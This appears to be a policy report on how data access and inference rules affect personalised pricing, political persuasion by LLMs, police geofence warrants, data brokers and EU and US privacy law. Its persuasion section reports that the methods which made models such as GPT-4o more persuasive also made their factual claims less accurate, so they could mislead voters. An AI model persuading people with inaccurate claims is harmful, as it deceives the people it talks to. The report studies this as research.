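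It is also unclear how much data and inference each contribute. The FTC's staff found that clients often supply their own customer data. These businesses already had the records and were paying for help using them, which suggests that inference was the scarcer input. But some tools also collect new data on shoppers' behaviour or import it from brokers, and the revenue figures do not separate the effect of better analysis from that of extra data. If retailers can personalise prices using only their own sales records, banning data brokers would not stop them.

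### Rules on personalised prices

Lawmakers are acting before better evidence is available. The Future of Privacy Forum counted more than 100 state and federal bills on the subject in 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* describes the main state laws.

| State | Main rule | Start |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Sellers must tell customers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price | November 2025 |
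| Maryland | Large food shops and food delivery services may not use personal data to charge an individual more for untaxed food | October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services may not personalise prices, with exceptions, and other businesses must disclose some online increases | July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Sellers may not use personal data to vary grocery prices, with exceptions | August 2027 |

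New York's disclosure law survived a free speech challenge from the National Retail Federation, as Loeb & Loeb notes. The state's legislature passed a broader ban in June 2026, but the governor had not signed it by early September. Besides restricting how companies use personal data, that bill would forbid them from collecting or sharing it to personalise prices.

The effect of these laws depends heavily on their exceptions for discounts. Suppose a shop's model predicts that half its customers will pay 20 dollars for a pack of coffee and the other half will pay only 16. The shop could set the price at 16 dollars and add a 4-dollar surcharge for the first group, or set it at 20 dollars and send the second group a 4-dollar coupon. Each customer pays the same either way, but Maryland's law forbids the surcharge and probably allows the coupon, because it exempts promotional offers. New Jersey's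 law exempts discounts only if the shop publishes the conditions and applies them uniformly, so a coupon based on a secret prediction would probably violate it. The New Jersey law also explicitly covers inferred data, so a shop could not avoid it by guessing a customer's income instead of buying the figure.

The FTC proposed an enforcement policy in August 2026 by a 2–0 vote, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). Under the proposal, a company should disclose that a price is personalised, on what basis and with what type of data, if customers would not expect it to be. Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026) explains that this includes prices based on inferences, such as how likely someone is to shop around. The FTC did not propose a general ban, and acknowledged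 that Congress had not given it the power to impose one (InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026)). Disclosure could also give researchers better evidence of which companies personalise their prices.

### Debating GPT-4

Experiments on political persuasion can vary the data and the model directly. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes 600 short online debates with 900 participants, on topics such as school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received six details about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

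Participants had 81 percent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent's side when the opponent was GPT-4 with the six details than when it was a human without them. Leaving out ties, this means GPT-4 would be the more persuasive of the two about 64 percent of the time. When GPT-4 did not have the details, the odds were 22 percent higher than with a human, a difference that could be due to chance. The details did not measurably help human opponents.

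Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally concluded that personal details had made GPT-4 more persuasive, but they withdrew that conclusion in September 2026. *Author Correction* (2026) explains that a calculation error had affected the direct comparison between GPT-4 with the details and GPT-4 without them. The estimated gain in odds is 49 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 3 percent to a gain of 128 percent, so the details may have helped a great deal or not at all. The comparison with human opponents is still valid, but it changes both the debater and the data, so it can't show which one mattered.

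### Personal details in experiments with 77,000 people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger set of experiments, which can detect smaller effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, they recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 LLMs on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

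The researchers personalised the conversations by putting the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, training models on conversations that included personal information, or using that information to select the most persuasive replies. The last two methods also used nine demographic and political facts, such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

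Changes to the model or its instructions usually had larger effects, as the table shows. A reward model is a second model that predicts which of several possible replies will change the person's mind most.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence | 2.29 |
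| Adding a reward model to open-source LLMs | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

With a reward model, a small version of Llama shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, which at least matched the older GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore gain more from retraining a free model than from buying files on voters. The reward model helped much less with models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively, adding only 0.63 points, not much more than personalisation did.

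The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A model could therefore mislead voters without knowing anything about them. A month later, roughly two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained.

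### Why the persuasion results may differ

After the correction, the two studies may not disagree. Salvi and colleagues' results are compatible with a negligible benefit from personal details. Their study had only 150 debates for each combination of opponent and information, too few to detect an effect as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found.

If the details did help GPT-4 more in the debates, the design may explain why. Participants argued assigned sides, so their arguments revealed little about what they believed. In the British experiments, people discussed their own opinions. A model could learn what mattered to them from the conversation, which would make details supplied beforehand less useful. A chatbot that collects such data while it talks doesn't need a data broker or access to old records.

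The form of personalisation may matter too. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven smaller studies, with 1,788 participants in total, in which ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile. Tailoring political messages to people's demographics had no such benefit in an earlier experiment that Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) discuss in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They warned that their result might be a lower bound, because they had tested one model and one set of instructions. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, argues that asking which kind of personalisation works best is more useful than asking whether it works at all.

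On the present evidence, the model and its instructions influence political opinions more than personal data does. But none of these experiments tested a model that had years of someone's private messages, or one that was told to exploit an addiction or a recent bereavement. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might make better use of the same data.

The experiments also leave out an important use of data, choosing whom to persuade. Suppose a campaign can pay for 10,000 conversations, and one voter in ten is undecided. If it picks voters at random, it will reach about 1,000 undecided ones. With a perfect list, it could reach 10,000, a tenfold gain and far more than any in the table. The audits of broker segments showed that real lists are much less accurate, but even if only 30 percent of the voters on a list were undecided, the campaign would reach three times as many undecided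 voters as it would by picking at random.

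## What have limits on data access achieved?

A campaign can target undecided voters only if it can get records that help identify them. An input rule, which limits collecting, keeping, selling or obtaining data, could therefore hinder the campaign without restricting its models. US courts, legislatures and regulators have imposed several such rules since 2018, and one large company has imposed a limit on itself.

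### What Carpenter and Chatrie decided

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search. In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that bank records and lists of dialled phone numbers fell outside this protection because customers had given the information to a business. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

In *Carpenter*, the court declined to apply the doctrine to records of the cell towers a phone has used. It reasoned that people can hardly avoid carrying phones, and that the records let police retrace anyone's past movements, even if nobody suspected that person at the time.

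*Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this reasoning to data held by app companies. Police investigating the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were near a crime. Google first supplied locations without names for every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. It then gave police two hours of movements for a smaller group, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

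The government argued that obtaining only two hours of data was not a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's Location History. On 29 June 2026 the court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. Location History recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, so two hours could produce 60 readings, each accurate to about 20 metres. The cell-tower records in *Carpenter* averaged 101 readings a day, and each narrowed a phone's location to an area of at least an eighth of a square mile. The majority also noted that Google repeatedly pressed users to turn the feature on without explaining how much it recorded.

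The ruling may change less than it seems to, because the police in this case already had a warrant. The justices left the lower courts to decide whether that warrant was specific enough and whether police had good enough grounds for each of its three steps. Police may carry on much as before if the three-step version meets those standards, but they will have to stop using geofence warrants if no version can. Chatrie will probably gain nothing, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), because courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant, even a defective one.

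Lower courts must also decide how far the reasoning extends to other searches that start without a suspect. The law firm Paul Weiss gives the example of police requests for the names of everyone who searched for a particular phrase. Colorado's highest court held that police needed a warrant for such a request, and Pennsylvania's held that they did not.

### Buying what police cannot demand

Both cases involved records that the government had compelled a company to hand over. Agencies that buy location data argue that their purchases are different because brokers sell the data willingly, and that buying what any advertiser could buy is not a search.

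Both sides can cite the *Chatrie* opinion. The majority wrote that police intrude on a person's privacy "when they demand the information", which fits the agencies' reading. But the court's official summary rejects the idea that people who use their phones normally have shared their data in a way that lets companies pass it freely to the government. A broker that sells data to an agency is also passing it to the government. Until a court decides whether purchases need a warrant too, the warrant requirement gives police a reason to buy records instead of demanding them.

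Congress could bar agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would do this, passed the House in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, led by Senator Wyden, now includes a version that would prohibit federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers. ModernAction's *Officially*, a page that tracks the bill, lists it as waiting in the Senate Judiciary Committee with no vote scheduled.

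The bill's prospects depend on a separate fight over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies compel US companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, and the agencies can search those communications for Americans' messages without a warrant. POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now* recounts that a 2024 House amendment to require a warrant for these searches failed on a 212–212 tie. Because the agencies badly want Section 702 renewed, reformers have tried to attach a ban on data purchases to the renewal.

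Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but a court had approved a year's collection in March, so the agencies can continue collecting for now. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that intelligence leaders asked Congress in November to restore it, and that by 18 November it was still unclear whether the annual defence bill would do so. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to renew it before the new Congress meets. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) expects the incoming Democratic majority to be more likely to reform it. Renewing it without conditions would therefore deprive reformers of their best opportunity to restrict data purchases.

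### When Google no longer had the data

While the courts argued over geofence warrants, Google stopped keeping location data in one place, so it could no longer answer the warrants. This is close to a natural experiment, because access to the data changed while Google's and the police's ability to analyse it did not get worse.

Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. More than 500 million people had turned on Location History, and Google kept all their records in one database, which an employee could search by place and time. In December 2023 Google announced that it would move the records onto users' devices. In its brief to the Supreme Court, Google (2026) stated that by July 2025 it had deleted or moved all the Location History records on its servers, and "can no longer respond to geofence warrants based on Location History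 data". Users can still back up their records to Google's cloud, but Reason's *Controversial Geofence Warrants Face Supreme Court Challenge* (2026) reports that Google encrypts the backups so that it can't read them.

Better AI would not restore this search. Even a model that could sort through a billion location records in minutes couldn't find which phones were near a bank if each phone held its own record and nobody knew which phones to check. Police who already have a suspect can still seek a warrant for that person's phone. The change therefore mainly protects people whom police have no reason to suspect, and the earlier searches covered many of them. One warrant that Google successfully challenged covered more than a thousand people attending funeral services at the Islamic Center of New Mexico. Another covered large parts of San Francisco for a total of two and a half days.

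Google's change had a stronger effect than its legal objections, though those were fairly effective. Since 2022 the company had objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants, and police never replied to over 2,500 of those objections. But lawyers had to read a warrant and write a letter for each objection, and Google still complied with warrants it considered valid.

Nobody has shown how many innocent people avoided police attention, or how many robberies went unsolved, because of Google's change, and the Supreme Court noted some uncertainty about how often geofence warrants worked before it. Police may also have turned to other companies that collect location data. NC Criminal Law gives the example of Starbucks, whose app gathers precise locations and whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep them. Google made the change voluntarily and could reverse it,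 whereas a legal limit on central storage would bind both Google and its competitors.

### Asking brokers one at a time

Most companies that hold location data don't want to give it up, and data brokers make money by selling it. California has gone further than any other state in regulating these brokers. Its Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gives residents rights that include asking a business what data it has on them and telling it to stop selling that data. Brokers must also register with the state. Two audits tested whether people could use these rights in practice.

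For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025), one California resident tried to ask all 543 registered brokers for a copy of any data they held. Removing duplicate entries and brokers that could not be reached or used left 454 requests. About 51.5 percent of these brokers responded within the 45 days the law allows, 5 percent replied late and 43 percent never replied, including 69 brokers that had acknowledged the request.

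Finding the right form or address and sending a request took 79 seconds on average, or ten hours for all 454 brokers. Brokers also demanded personal details to confirm the researcher's identity, and a few wanted a full Social Security number. Only 22 brokers sent back any data about the researcher, and most of those that replied said they had none. Finding those 22 required giving a name and email address to hundreds of companies that may not already have had them.

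The second audit, *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026), checked brokers' websites for the figures California requires them to publish on how many privacy requests they receive and how they deal with them. Of 522 registered brokers, 9 percent published all the required figures, and 45 percent published none. Brokers that left out some or all of the figures may still have deleted data when asked. Those that reported figures said they had fulfilled more than 80 percent of requests of most kinds.

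The researchers' inspection of 250 brokers' request forms is more informative. They estimate that 43 percent of brokers gave people no way to exercise at least one of their rights, and that 64 percent made requests harder in at least one way, such as requiring the same details in several forms. One broker required eight CAPTCHA puzzles in a row. About 37 percent demanded proof of identity for requests where California law forbids it.

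Both audits tested a system in which people had to find and contact each broker themselves, and a broker could keep most of its data just by being tedious to deal with.

### One request to every broker

California's Delete Act of 2023 replaced hundreds of separate deletion requests to data brokers with one. The state opened its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August. A resident enters identifiers such as a name, email address and phone number. The platform converts these into scrambled codes, and each broker applies the same method to its own records. If two codes match, the broker must delete what it has on that person, including its inferences, unless an exemption applies.

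Brokers must repeat the process at least every 45 days, and a newer law shortens that period to 30 days, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California’s Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*. A broker that reacquires the person's data must delete it again. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here* explains that brokers also may not sell new data about anyone who has made a request.

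White reports in *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike* that about 30 percent of brokers began processing requests in the first week. By early October, more than 550,000 people had signed up and over 650 brokers were on the registry. CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, announced in its *DROP FAQ* (2026) that at least one broker had deleted data for 99 percent of these people, and that 100 or more brokers had done so for 70 percent.

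This is a large improvement by the standard of the audits, since few people would ever have sent 100 separate requests. But the figures count brokers rather than records. If 100 of 650 brokers delete someone's file, the other 550 may have had no file, claimed an exemption, failed to find a match or not finished. The brokers also report the results themselves, and the independent audits that could check them do not begin until 2028. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), a warning issued in September, reports that the agency had found brokers giving false information when they registered.

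Matching can also miss the most revealing data. Location histories are usually linked to a phone's advertising ID rather than an email address, and entering that ID in DROP is optional. Someone who enters only an email address may get a marketing profile deleted while their location history stays on sale.

The biggest limitation is that people have to request deletion. Around 1.4 percent of California's roughly 39 million residents had signed up by October. For those people, deletion may remove a home address or a list of visits to a clinic. It will barely affect what a broker can learn about the general population, because the other 98 percent are still in the data.

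Penalties could make brokers take the rules seriously. Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* gives the fine for an unprocessed request as $200 per person per day, so a broker that ignored all 550,000 people could in theory owe $110 million a day. The fines so far have been much smaller. According to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*, a Virginia broker agreed in September to pay $36,400 for registering late. That equals 182 days at the $200 daily rate for that offence. Even so, PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks* reports that the registry grew from 459 brokers in spring 2025 to over 575 by February 2026. It has kept growing since.

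DROP does not cover the brokers' customers. A business that bought someone's data from a broker has been able to refuse to delete it because it did not collect the data from that person. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) describes a law, signed on 27 September, that ends this exception from January 2027. People will still have to guess which businesses bought their data and contact each one separately. The law applies only to businesses, so people cannot use it to make a police force or intelligence agency delete data it has bought.

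### Punishing sellers after the fact

Federal regulators have mostly acted against one company at a time. The FTC's order against General Motors cut off a source of driving data, and the commission has issued similar orders against location brokers. In 2024 it barred X-Mode Social and its successor, Outlogic, from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics and churches. That December it announced a comparable order against Gravy Analytics, and another that barred the broker Mobilewalla from collecting data in advertising auctions for any purpose except bidding.

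The Mobilewalla order targets the practice that makes bid requests a rich source for brokers, but it binds only Mobilewalla. The Gravy Analytics order has exceptions for national security and law enforcement, so it still permits some of the government purchases that most worry privacy campaigners. The FTC's broker orders may have made the trade riskier, but they did not end it, since the sample that a broker gave *L'Echo* dated from 2025, after all of them had been announced.

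Fines for past sales can take even longer. In 2018 *The New York Times* revealed that phone companies had sold access to customers' locations, which reached stalkers and people posing as police. Six years later, according to *location data*, a collection of posts by Bode, Cushing and Masnick on the news site Techdirt, the Federal Communications Commission sought fines of $91 million from T-Mobile, $57 million from AT&T and $48 million from Verizon. A federal appeals court then threw out AT&T's fine, ruling that the commission's procedure had denied the company its right to a jury trial.

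In June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with the commission by eight votes to one. A loss would have made it much harder for the commission to fine anyone for selling location data. But the decision is a weak deterrent. It came eight years after the sales were revealed, and Bode expects that collecting the fines could take years more and that they will amount to only a fraction of what the companies earned.

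Two federal measures restrict foreign buyers directly. A 2024 law forbids brokers to sell Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 adds Cuba and Venezuela. The rule applies to precise locations from more than 1,000 devices, even if the seller has removed the names, and to any number of locations at certain government sites. It also requires sellers to make other foreign buyers promise not to pass the data on to those countries.

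A hostile government could still set up a marketing firm in a friendly country and make that promise. Brokers have sent free samples to European reporters, which suggests that sellers do not always check carefully who is asking. A year after the Justice Department's rule took effect, US Central Command disclosed reports of adversaries tracking American personnel. This suggests the rules may have failed but does not prove it, since brokers may have sold the data before the rule took effect. California now requires brokers to declare whether they have sold data to the four countries in the 2024 law, which could give investigators leads if brokers answer truthfully.

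### How long does old data stay useful?

Critics of input rules point out that nobody can retrieve data once it has been sold. A deletion order applies to the company it names, and perhaps to that company's known customers, but not to anyone else who has a copy. The FTC's order against Gravy Analytics, for example, could not affect the copies that hackers had stolen.

Defenders of access limits reply that such copies become outdated. A broker's customers pay for a continuous supply because they want to know where people are now, so once a rule stops that supply, the existing copies lose value every month. The argument is plausible, but there seems to be no good measurement of how quickly they lose value, and the rate must depend on the kind of fact.

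Some facts are useful only briefly. A missile crew can't use last year's record of where a unit slept, and a burglar has no use for a wedding date after the wedding. Addresses stay useful longer. If one person in ten moves each year, a list of home addresses is still 73 percent correct after three years and 59 percent correct after five. That would be accurate enough for an advertiser but frustrating for an arrest team. Other facts lose little of their usefulness over time. Some of the phone records that exposed Jeffrey Burrill were more than two years old when he resigned, but what they suggested about his private life still mattered.

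Cutting off the supply of new data therefore protects soldiers, protesters and people hiding from a violent partner better than it protects someone whose diagnosis or sexual orientation is already in a broker's file. To protect the second group, a rule has to take effect before their data is first sold. Better models may also keep old data useful for longer, for instance by predicting where someone is likely to be from a record of their past routine.

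The objection about public information is harder to answer. California's privacy law exempts government records and much of what people have made public themselves, and the Fourth Amendment has never required police to get a warrant to read a public post. Most of the profiling and re-identification experiments used this material. If Congress banned every government purchase of data and every Californian signed up for DROP, an agent could still profile a named person from the open web. It would find less, because some websites that sell people's details would have had to remove them, but it could still read a Reddit user's remark about a hook turn.

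## Can the law regulate inferences and their uses?

Use rules limit which inferences people may draw or act on, wherever the data came from. They could apply even to a public remark about a hook turn, which no limit on data collection can hide. A use rule could let a company read the remark but forbid it from basing the writer's prices on the city the remark reveals. Privacy scholars have argued for such rules for years, and European and US laws now contain several.

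### The inference economy

Most privacy laws give people some control over their own data. Solow-Niederman argues that machine learning has created an "inference economy" in which this approach no longer works. People can't tell which harmless-looking facts to protect, and companies can apply patterns learned from strangers, as Mary's insurer did. The resulting inferences, which Solow-Niederman calls "information that might be about you", fall outside laws written for data that identifies a particular person.

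Solow-Niederman would have the law manage the relationships among the organisations that collect data, the organisations that process it, and the people affected. For example, a shop with years of receipts and a software firm with a good model depend on each other, so a regulator could set conditions on their contract. In a favourable review, *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences*, Ohm (2021) points out that Solow-Niederman's article leaves for later work the hard question of how a law can stop harmful inferences without also stopping scientific ones.

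### A right to reasonable inferences

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people see, correct, delete and move their data, and object to its use. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt argued that these rights are much weaker for inferences, which they called "economy class" personal data. They found that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had limited data protection law to the data that goes into a decision, so anyone who disputed the evaluation itself had to rely on other laws. In a 2017 case, for example, the court accepted that a trainee accountant's exam answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, but said he could not use the right of correction to change wrong answers.

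Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a new right covering "high-risk" inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy, damages someone's reputation, or guides an important decision despite being hard to verify. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are reliable. People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

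The German furniture shop's credit scores show how hard the test would be to apply. The shop could show that customers who mistyped their email address defaulted more often, but a regulator or court would still have to decide whether a typo is an acceptable reason to refuse someone credit, especially when about 95 percent of the people who make one will pay. The same question would probably come up again with each new kind of data.

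### Should the type of data matter?

Existing laws avoid some of these judgements by protecting listed types of sensitive data more strictly. In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) calls this approach a dead end. Many of these laws also protect data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact. A grocery receipt therefore becomes health data if it can reveal an illness, and Solove concludes that most organisations are already breaking the law. He prefers rules based on harm and risk. Aggarwal (2024), another law professor, similarly suggests focusing on harmful uses, because restricting inferences themselves could sacrifice benefits that nobody can yet foresee.

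Rules based on harm are harder to apply in advance than rules based on the type of data. A clerk can see whether a form asks for someone's religion, but can't know how every later buyer of the data will use a postcode.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum, who criticize "conceptual overfitting", think the mistake is to rely on data type alone. In Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, each social setting has its own norms for who may pass what information to whom. A laboratory may send a pregnancy test result to the patient's doctor in confidence, but sending the same result to her employer would violate the norm.

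Engelmann and Nissenbaum point out that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, already works this way. It specifies who may receive different kinds of health information and what they may do with it. They would judge a new restriction by whether it serves the purposes of the setting, such as learning in a school. They acknowledge that some flows of information have no established norm. Chatbots are probably one such case, since people have only recently begun confiding in them.

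### Which inferences do people accept?

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, looked for such norms among 18 regular ChatGPT users in the US. A tool analysed each participant's chat history, drew inferences, and showed the messages behind them. Each participant picked six inferences that stood out, and the tool added the ones it rated most sensitive. Participants rated 215 inferences in total.

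Participants were mostly curious rather than upset, and their comfort averaged about 4 on a 5-point scale, but 14 of the 18 felt uncomfortable with at least one inference. Participants considered 166 of the inferences accurate, but did not think 23 of those were useful for the system to know. Inferences that were both intrusive and surprising had the lowest average comfort rating, 1.7, while intrusive but unsurprising ones averaged 3.2.

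Comfort also depended heavily on who would use the inferences. It averaged 3.75 when the chatbot's provider used them to improve its conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used them to choose ads, and 2.34 when outside tools used them to take actions for the user. Comfort with the provider's use also varied by type of information, averaging 4.17 for inferences about interests and 3.11 for inferences about relationships.

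These results fit contextual integrity better than a rule based only on data type. It isn't clear whether the recipient or the purpose mattered more, because each question combined the two. The sample was small, and the participants were fairly young, very familiar with AI and willing to let a research tool read their chats. They rated a company they had chosen to use, so their answers are weak evidence of what people would accept from an employer or the police.

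### European rulings on inferences and scores

Since Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote, the Court of Justice has extended the GDPR's protection to more inferences. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, including partners' names. In 2022, the court ruled in case C-184/20 that publishing a partner's name can count as processing sensitive data, because readers can deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. In 2024, it held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data, even if the medicine is only probably for the customer.

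The rulings stop companies from escaping the stricter rules by holding only indirect evidence, but they bring the law closer to the result Solove warned about. Deducing someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name takes no special skill, but if the test becomes what a capable model could deduce, almost any long record of someone's life might qualify as sensitive.

In Case C-634/21, decided by the EU Court of Justice in 2023, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit bureau SCHUFA. The bureau told the applicant the score but not how it had weighted the data. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, but SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under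 SCHUFA's interpretation, the bureau would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank would have been unable to explain it.

Wachter and Mittelstadt also warned that trade secret law would shield companies' models and inferences. The court reduced that obstacle in 2025, in a case where a phone company had refused an Austrian a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. A company must now explain, in terms the person can understand, which data it used and how. If it claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

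### The AI Act's bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain AI practices since February 2025. One of these prohibitions is clearly an input rule, and the rest are mainly use rules.

| What Article 5 prohibits | Type of rule |
|---|---|
| Scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases | Input |
| Using biometric data, such as faces, to infer a person's race, politics, union membership, religion or sexual orientation | Use |
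| Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Use |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Use |
| Scoring people's social behaviour or personality in ways that lead to unjustified treatment | Use |
| Manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm | Use |
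| Live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions | Use |

The ban on biometric inferences would cover the classifiers that guessed sexual orientation from faces, but not the models that inferred politics from Facebook Likes or income from Reddit comments, because those used no biometric data. The European Commission's guidelines also limit the emotion ban to biometric data. That ban stops an employer from using a camera to detect anger in workers' faces, but not from analysing the wording of their emails. These bans therefore do not cover most inference from text, where LLMs have made the greatest difference. Companies that draw such inferences must still comply with the GDPR.

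The crime-prediction ban still allows police to use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act and the GDPR. The AI Act changes moved faster. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* dates the deal to 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it in June, keeping the Act's main provisions and adding a ban on "nudifier" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

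The GDPR changes are still under negotiation. The Commission proposed that data should not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. This could have weakened protection for records like the redacted interviews in which LLM agents identified some of the speakers. EU governments rejected that change in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The governments would still allow companies to train AI on sensitive data, subject to new safeguards (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, had warned that the Commission's original proposal would weaken protection for sensitive data, including facts that AI infers.

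Companies could also train models on other personal data without consent if they had a "legitimate interest", although people could object, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position. Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and final negotiations can't start before then.

The Commission also proposed loosening the rules on automated decisions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, explains that the GDPR generally bans decisions made solely by machine, with exceptions such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. A lender could then more easily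 justify refusing loans based on a score alone, which would reduce the practical effect of the SCHUFA ruling.

Governments had dropped the change from their draft by March 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Parliament's draft report in June also largely kept the existing safeguards, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

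### California and Washington

California's Consumer Privacy Act treats an inference as personal information if a business uses it to build a profile of someone. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that businesses must disclose these inferences on request, even those drawn from public sources. The law may therefore cover a home city that a company infers from a Reddit comment, even if it doesn't cover the comment itself. The company doesn't have to reveal the algorithm behind the inference, and it can usually keep making such inferences after disclosing them.

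From January 2027, California will also regulate automated decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. Businesses that use software to replace human judgement in these decisions will have to notify people, explain the logic on request, and usually let people opt out or appeal to a human. Regulators dropped behavioural advertising from the rules before adopting them, so these requirements will not apply to choosing which advertisements someone sees.

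Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most businesses in March 2024, addresses inferences more directly. Its definition of health data includes information that a business derives from non-health data to link a person with a health condition. A business needs consent to collect or share such data unless this is necessary to provide something the customer requested, and it needs a separate signed authorisation to sell the data. A retailer that uses a customer's purchases to calculate the probability that she is pregnant creates health data under this definition, although a record of her buying deodorant is not ordinarily health data.

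### A shop that predicts pregnancy

The best-known example of such a calculation comes from the American retailer Target. In 2012 the journalist Charles Duhigg reported in *The New York Times Magazine* that Target's statisticians had studied the purchases of women on its baby registry. They identified about 25 products, including unscented lotion and mineral supplements, that together suggested pregnancy. Target could then give other shoppers a pregnancy score, estimate their due dates and time its coupons accordingly.

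Duhigg also described a father near Minneapolis who complained that Target was sending baby coupons to his teenage daughter, and later learned that she was pregnant. The story relies on an employee's account. It also doesn't prove that the score was accurate, because a store that sends enough baby coupons will reach some pregnant teenagers by chance.

Target already had the purchase records, so a ban on data brokers would not have prevented it from predicting pregnancies. A rule restricting how companies use data could have, but someone would first have had to discover what Target was doing. Shoppers seldom know why they receive a coupon, and Target reportedly placed baby products beside unrelated items such as lawnmowers to make the selection look random.

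In the EU or California, a shopper could ask for her data and might find the score in her file. The Commission's original Omnibus proposal would let companies refuse or charge for more of these requests, such as those made for reasons other than data protection. EDRi (2026) argues that this would weaken a central tool for uncovering profiling and discrimination. Uber drivers have also used access requests to defend their employment rights, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

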